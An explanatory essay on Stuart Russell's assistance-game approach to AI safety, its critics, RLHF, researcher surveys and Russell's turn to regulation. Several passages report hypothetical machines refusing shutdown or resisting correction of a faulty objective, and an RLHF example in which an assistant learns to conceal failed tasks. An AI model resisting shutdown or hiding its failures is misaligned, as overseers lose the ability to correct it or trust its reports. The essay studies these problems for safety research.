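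But the machine can also refuse to switch off, keep studying people until it knows what they want, and then act. Suppose people on their own would achieve 60% of the possible value, and the extra study loses 5% of it. Guessing is then worth 50% of the possible value, switching off 60%, and studying first 95%. A machine that is much more capable than people will usually prefer to study first. It can also become a problem before it finishes learning, because it can foresee that it will learn, which gives it a reason to protect itself now.

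If the machine reaches the right answer, people get what they want. But it interprets the evidence by a rule its designers wrote, and a faulty rule can lead it to the wrong answer however much it observes. In the post's example, the machine's goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It asks for the colour, is told it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. People would want to rewrite the rule, but the machine has as much reason to stop them as a machine with a fixed objective would.

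Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already shown how a single programming error could have this effect. (CIRL is the old name for assistance games.) In his example, a human recommends actions and a machine decides whether to follow them. A safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 if a parameter θ is 0, and −50 if θ is 1. θ depends on what the human wants, and its two values are equally likely. The machine doesn't know θ, but it can learn about it from the recommendations.

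Suppose there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine then calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. θ is still uncertain, but both values are greater than 1, so the machine takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of cases (0.1 × 0.5) the result is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if everything else went perfectly and earned 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it.

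Carey then hard-coded the machine to obey a shutdown instruction. This worked, and the human could now get an average of 0.9, but only if the machine could not avoid situations in which people could give the instruction. Rewarding it for shutting down made the healthy machine shut down too. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down failed if avoiding the switch brought even a slight benefit. He concluded that designers need a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify, works even if they get the rest wrong, and gives the machine a slight incentive to keep it. He thought someone could probably describe such a system within Russell's framework.

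Carey's result has gained some acceptance among Russell's colleagues. Andrew Critch of Russell's centre co-wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which cites Carey as showing that a machine may still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly.

Russell replied to Yudkowsky in the Astral Codex Ten post that the machine could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had assigned zero probability to everything else at the start, for example by assuming that people want a universe of paperclips in one of three colours. If it started with a broad enough range of possibilities, the evidence would lead it away from such ideas. He also said that "keep observing" is an action like any other, so unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the machine should propose it and let people say no.

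Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating once more evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering it, even if it is still uncertain. He believed that with any learning rule people now know how to write, the machine would still be far from true human values when it stopped. A perfect rule would produce a machine that does what people want, but the machine still wouldn't let them change the rule.

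According to the post, the crux is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell thought a small error would be tolerable, because people who got 99.9% of the value they could have had would still be far better off than without the machine. But that assumes a small mistake in the rule causes only a small loss of value, and his own example of the sky suggests otherwise. Even if a rule correctly inferred every human preference except one, an optimiser could push whatever the rule missed to an extreme.

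Other defenders of assistance games accept that a bad starting distribution is dangerous but treat it as a separate problem. If the machine reasons well and the true preferences are among the possibilities it considers, it may be right when it refuses to shut down. This is a fair reply to the claim that uncertainty is useless, but it is less help to anyone who wanted the off switch as insurance against a bad starting distribution. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who discussed the matter with Russell, understood him to hope that cognitive science could keep pace with AI, so that the best available account of human preferences would always be good enough.

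Yudkowsky also argued that nobody knows how to give a modern AI system this kind of uncertainty. Engineers can train a system to make a webcam image look a certain way, but they don't know how to give it a goal about the actual paperclips in front of the camera. Russell answered that this applies to deep learning, not to all AI, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program.

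A more practical problem is that exact solutions to assistance games are usually too hard to compute. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend the approach in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* by identifying a class of games that a robot can solve exactly and quickly. They also show that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can make a robot impossible to correct in the short term, even in a very simple game.

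In their example, a human and a robot take turns stacking blocks, and the human has one of two shapes in mind. At one point the shape she wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block at the side or on top. She places one at the side. If the robot assumes she is acting as though she were alone, her move is only weak evidence, and the probability it gives the right shape rises from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). A robot that began 80% sure of the wrong shape is still about 67% sure of it, and builds it. It would also have built the wrong shape if she had put the block on top.

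Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes instead that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. A block at the side then means one shape and a block on top means the other, so the robot can identify the right shape from a single move, even if it started out nearly sure of the wrong one. This makes the robot easier for people to correct. But it has both possible shapes on its list from the start, and Carey and Yudkowsky were worried about a machine whose list, or whose way of interpreting the evidence, is wrong.

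### Is argument the right method?

Even if Russell is right about the standard model and has a workable replacement, he might be going about the change the wrong way. The Facebook thread is discouraging. LeCun complained in it that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair*, and Russell answered Zador by asking whether 2 + 2 had stopped being 4. Neither side conceded much, although Bengio wrote that he liked Russell's approach.

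LeCun also had a professional reason to distrust arguments from theory. In an earlier dispute with Ali Rahimi, he said a similar attitude had led the machine learning field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked. Researchers who built their careers on methods that worked before anyone could explain them may not accept that theory has to come first this time.

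In 2022 the safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside described a field that was still hard to persuade with Russell's approach. They wrote that "safety" and "value alignment" were "generally toxic words" among machine learning researchers, who often dismissed talk of superintelligence as science fiction. Safety was becoming more normal by being associated with topics these researchers already respected, such as reliability and robustness to adversarial inputs. This suggests that researchers take up a new problem more readily when it resembles their existing technical work than when someone tells them their field rests on a mistake. When a reader objected that a survey showed more sympathy for Russell's argument, the reply was that the description came mainly from Hendrycks's own experience, and that agreeing a problem is important is different from thinking anyone should work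 on it now.

Russell had some evidence on the other side. He told Pinker about a letter from a former president of AAAI, who wrote that five years earlier "everyone thought Stuart was nuts, but Stuart was right", and credited him with bringing concern about the risks into the AI community. That is only one letter, but it came from the kind of person Russell was trying to persuade. His image-recognition example is also close to the approach Hendrycks and Woodside favour in their account.

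Russell also presented his case to political scientists, at a roundtable on *Human Compatible* at the American Political Science Association's 2020 meeting. His three critics worked on institutions and policy more than on algorithms. Allan Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, Rob Reich directed an ethics centre at Stanford, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, worked on technology policy at Stanford. Even if every AI researcher agreed with Russell, someone would still have to get companies to use the safer designs.

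Three disagreements run through these objections:

- **Whether argument can convince researchers.** Russell thinks it can, though he expects few of them to admit it. Hendrycks and Woodside's account suggests that respectable technical problems do more. LeCun wanted at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine before debating its dangers.
- **Whether a usable alternative exists.** Russell says that the revised model is unfinished but heading in the right direction. Yudkowsky thinks it leaves out the ability to correct a machine whose designers made a mistake, which is when people would most need it.
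- **Whether researchers' beliefs decide what companies build.** LeCun told Russell that his examples had "nothing to do with AI per se" and were problems of law, economics and policy. Russell himself wrote in the same thread that people couldn't switch off Facebook's platform because it belonged to a corporation built to maximise profit. Shah now expects safety research to largely keep up with AI's capabilities, and governance to fall behind.

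## How far the field has moved since 2020

More AI researchers accept Russell's account of the danger than did in 2016, and AI companies now routinely learn part of a system's objective from people instead of writing it by hand. But their usual method does not leave the machine uncertain about the objective, and that uncertainty was supposed to make Russell's revised model safe. Forecasters now expect human-level AI sooner, and Russell has turned increasingly to governments.

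### What researchers think of the argument

The best evidence on researchers' opinions comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. For some questions, respondents read a 2014 passage in which Russell says the main concern is not "spooky emergent consciousness" but a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions. He then states the Midas problem mathematically, for a system whose objective leaves out some of the variables it controls. Respondents say whether this is an important problem and how valuable it is to work on today compared with other problems in AI.

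*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the survey answers from 2016. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports those from 2022, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports those from 2023.

| Year | People who took the survey | Response rate | Problem is very important or among the most important | More valuable to work on now than other problems | Less valuable |
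|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 39% | 8% | 63% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 58% | 27% | 40% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 54% | only charted | only charted |

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* described the first results as "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. That was generous, since nearly two thirds of respondents thought the problem less valuable to work on than other problems. By 2022 the share who thought it more valuable had tripled but was still a minority. Grace and colleagues plotted the 2023 answers without printing percentages, and wrote that respondents still did not generally think the problem more valuable to work on than others.

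AI Impacts gives many of its questions to a random subset of respondents, so fewer people may have answered Russell's question than the table suggests. Its general question about safety research went to 167 people in 2016 and 263 in 2022. If Russell's question went to similar numbers, the rise from 39% to 58% is about four times the standard error, which is much too large to have happened by chance. The small fall in 2023 could easily be chance.

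The 2022 survey closed in early August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the public alarm that followed can't explain the rise. Russell's book and the new edition of his textbook came out between the first two surveys, but so did several generations of much better language models. The respondents were also mostly different people, so the rise may come from newcomers who found the argument obvious rather than from older researchers who changed their minds. Some of those newcomers may have learned the argument in a course, as Russell hoped, but the surveys don't measure how many.

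Critics of the surveys suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation did not mention risk, that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and that only about 10% said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them. People who had barely thought about the subject gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as everyone else. This is a good defence of the extinction figures, but Grace offers no such breakdown for Russell's question.

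The wording of that question probably favors Russell. Respondents see his name and his argument but no reply to it, and three of the five answers begin with "yes". This would inflate the percentages in every year, so it affects the trend less.

Respondents also judged only Russell's description of the problem, not his proposal that the field give up the standard model. A researcher could call the Midas problem very important and still believe that existing methods will solve it. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

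AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. The *FAQ* listed the results as coming soon, but the October 2025 paper includes no data after 2023, and the 2023 figures seem to be the latest published.

### Do they know it, and does reading it help?

In 2020 Russell suspected that most people at the big machine learning conference didn't know what the argument was. Field (2025) found some support for this in a survey of 111 AI experts, mostly academics, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the tendency of machines with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, which is the point of Russell's coffee example. A third were just as unfamiliar with the alignment problem, compared with 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

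Nobody seems to have counted how many AI courses cover the revised model, so these figures are also a rough guide to teaching. They suggest that the warnings in the opening chapter of Russell's textbook have not become common knowledge in the way its methods have. Some people may still know the idea without the name, since about half of Field's respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

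People who knew the safety literature were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, which would help Russell's strategy because unfamiliarity is easier to correct than disagreement. But worried people have more reason to read the literature, and about 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who know the terms from their work.

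Field also tested persuasion directly by having participants rate nine statements about AI, read one of four short texts, and rate the statements again. One of the texts was from "Of Myths and Moonshine", the 2014 essay by Russell that AI Impacts quotes in its surveys. Readers found it the most convincing of the four, but none of the texts shifted opinion significantly. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the final part, so the test could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also weak evidence of what a semester's course would do.

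Vael Gates and Collin Burns tested the same essay in a 2022 pilot study, in which 28 machine learning researchers rated eight introductions to AI safety, and Russell's came fifth. Pieces that machine learning researchers had written for their peers did best, and readers complained about philosophical arguments, speculation and a lack of empirical evidence. Russell is also an AI researcher, but he argues from general principles in the essay. The pilot was tiny, but its results fit Hendrycks and Woodside's experience that researchers respond better to a technical problem than to a warning.

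### Is learning from human feedback a conversion?

The biggest change in practice since 2020 is the spread of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to turn a language model into a helpful assistant. In its usual form it works like this:

1. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text, and usually train it further on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
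3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r that predicts which answer people will choose.
4. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that its answers get high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

The usual formula in step 3 is

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A leads by 2, it is about 88%.

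Steps 2 and 3 are close to what Russell asked for. Nobody writes down what a good answer is, and the reward model infers it from people's behaviour, much as in inverse reinforcement learning. Step 4, however, treats the score as a fixed objective and trains the assistant towards it as if it were correct. This is the standard model again, except that the objective is learned from people's behaviour instead of specified by developers. The penalty for drifting is there because the score may be wrong, but it only limits how far the optimisation can go. It gives the assistant no reason to ask a question or to accept being switched off.

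Suppose an assistant cannot finish a task and can either admit this or hide it. If people don't notice the concealment, and 70% of the time prefer the answer that looks complete, the reward model will score concealment about 0.85 higher than honesty. Step 4 then trains the assistant to conceal. In an assistance game, the machine would treat those choices as evidence from people who can be fooled, and people don't usually want to be fooled. But it would need a good model of how they make mistakes. Carey's and Yudkowsky's worry about a machine that interprets the evidence by a faulty rule therefore applies here too.

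Russell has made a similar criticism of RLHF. *AssistanceZero*, a 2025 paper he wrote with Cassidy Laidlaw, Dragan and others, argues that RLHF can reward deception and that assistance games avoid this. He also has a more basic worry about language models, telling CNN in 2023 that nobody knows whether they have "their own internal goals that they've learned", or what those goals might be. If they do, developers know even less about what their machine is pursuing than the designer of a chess program does, and a good reward model would not reveal what those goals are.

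Developers keep collecting feedback and retraining their models when faults appear, roughly as LeCun predicted in 2019. He could cite RLHF in support of his position at least as easily as Russell could. Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them already worried about safety, developed the deep learning version of RLHF in 2017, outside the academic mainstream that Russell was trying to win over.

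*AssistanceZero* is better evidence of progress on the revised model itself. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in the block-building video game Minecraft, where an assistant has to help a person build a structure without being told what it is. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas Robbie in Russell's paperclip example had to learn a single number. The researchers extended AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, with a neural network that predicts the person's actions and goals, so the assistant can plan while unsure of the goal. The assistant did better than those trained by imitation or ordinary reinforcement learning, and human players needed fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help.

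This answers part of the complaint that assistance games are too hard to compute. It is still a long way from an assistant that writes software or gives medical advice, where nobody can list the possible goals as arrangements of blocks. No leading company is known to train its main models this way. Some researchers keep to the old methods because they lack new ones, and that reason is now only slightly weaker.

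Companies have become more willing to treat a misaligned model as a reason not to sell it. According to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. Russell commented, "I think it's about time." The decision is closer to Shah's prediction that developers would take visible faults seriously than to a change in how AI is built, because a company can cancel one product over its behaviour without deciding that the way it builds all its products is wrong.

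### A shorter deadline

Russell's strategy was slow, which seemed reasonable in 2020. In *Human Compatible* he estimated that human-level AI was about eighty years away, and he called this more conservative than most AI researchers' estimates. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. Grace and colleagues report that this date was almost the same in the 2022 survey but had moved up to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

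Some people who build these systems now expect something like it much sooner. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally estimating it at 65%. Legg uses the term to mean roughly a machine that can do the mental tasks people typically can. That is less demanding than outperforming people at everything, so the forecasts are not directly comparable. Respondents to the surveys also gave very different dates depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question.

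But even a moderate chance that Legg is right is bad for a strategy that relies on textbooks. A second-year student who learned AI from the fourth edition in autumn 2020, and went straight on to a five-year doctorate, would finish in 2028 and might then start teaching the revised model. Persuading established researchers could work faster, but the surveys show that many who agree with Russell about the problem don't think it deserves priority.

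### Russell's turn to outside pressure

Russell's public campaigning on AI in general grew sharply in 2023. In 2015 he had helped write an open letter calling for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, which was still persuasion from within. The letter he signed in March 2023 called on AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. In May he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

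That July he testified to a US Senate subcommittee. He now had a list of proposals, which he had not had when he spoke to Delaney. It included a compulsory off switch for systems that copied themselves or broke into other computers, and the recall of systems that broke the rules. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. He said this was only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

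Russell also helped found the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit on AI there. Such an association can help change the field from within by giving researchers somewhere to present safety work, and it can also reach the officials who write the rules.

Russell most recently stated his position in an October 2026 interview with The Information. According to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it because it had led people to think that the only solution was a machine that knew exactly what they wanted, which he considered unattainable. He also thought it was a mistake to treat alignment as something developers do once and then leave the system to work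 by itself.

Russell was restating his case for the revised model, not changing his theory, since a machine that knows exactly what people want has no uncertainty left. But the result is awkward for his strategy of persuading the field from within. The field adopted his vocabulary, which his textbook also teaches, and by his own account many people attached it to the idea he was arguing against. A survey that finds more researchers familiar with "alignment" may therefore be a poor measure of how many have understood him.

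InternetUA reports that in the same interview Russell criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development, and called instead for mandatory government certification of models before release. He compared the models to passenger aircraft, which may not fly without long testing and a safety certificate.

Certification would reverse the order Russell favoured in *Human Compatible*, where safe designs were to come before general regulation. The comparison with aircraft is also imperfect, because regulators can certify aircraft only thanks to engineers' extensive knowledge of why they fail. If nobody can yet show that a general-purpose AI system is safe, a strict certification requirement would in effect ban new ones until somebody can, and Russell opposed a ban on AI research in 2020. He could reply that companies could still do research and would only be barred from selling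 the result. But a dangerous system could do harm inside the company that built it, before anyone applied for a certificate.

Russell has not given up on persuading the field. In the middle of his 2023 campaign for regulation, he told CNN that AI needed rebuilding on a different foundation, and he was still publishing research on assistance games two years later. His work within the field and his campaign also depend on each other. A legal duty to prove safety would give companies a reason to want the designs he has been working on, whatever their researchers believe, and regulators would need researchers to tell them what counts as proof. But he no longer wants governments to wait for the field to finish rebuilding AI.

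Bengio made a different appeal in October 2026, when he urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier AI companies. People who follow his advice can stay in the discipline, and Russell has spent his own career at a university. Their departure might even help Russell's strategy if they developed alternatives to the standard model elsewhere, but it would also leave fewer people inside the companies who might want to use those alternatives.
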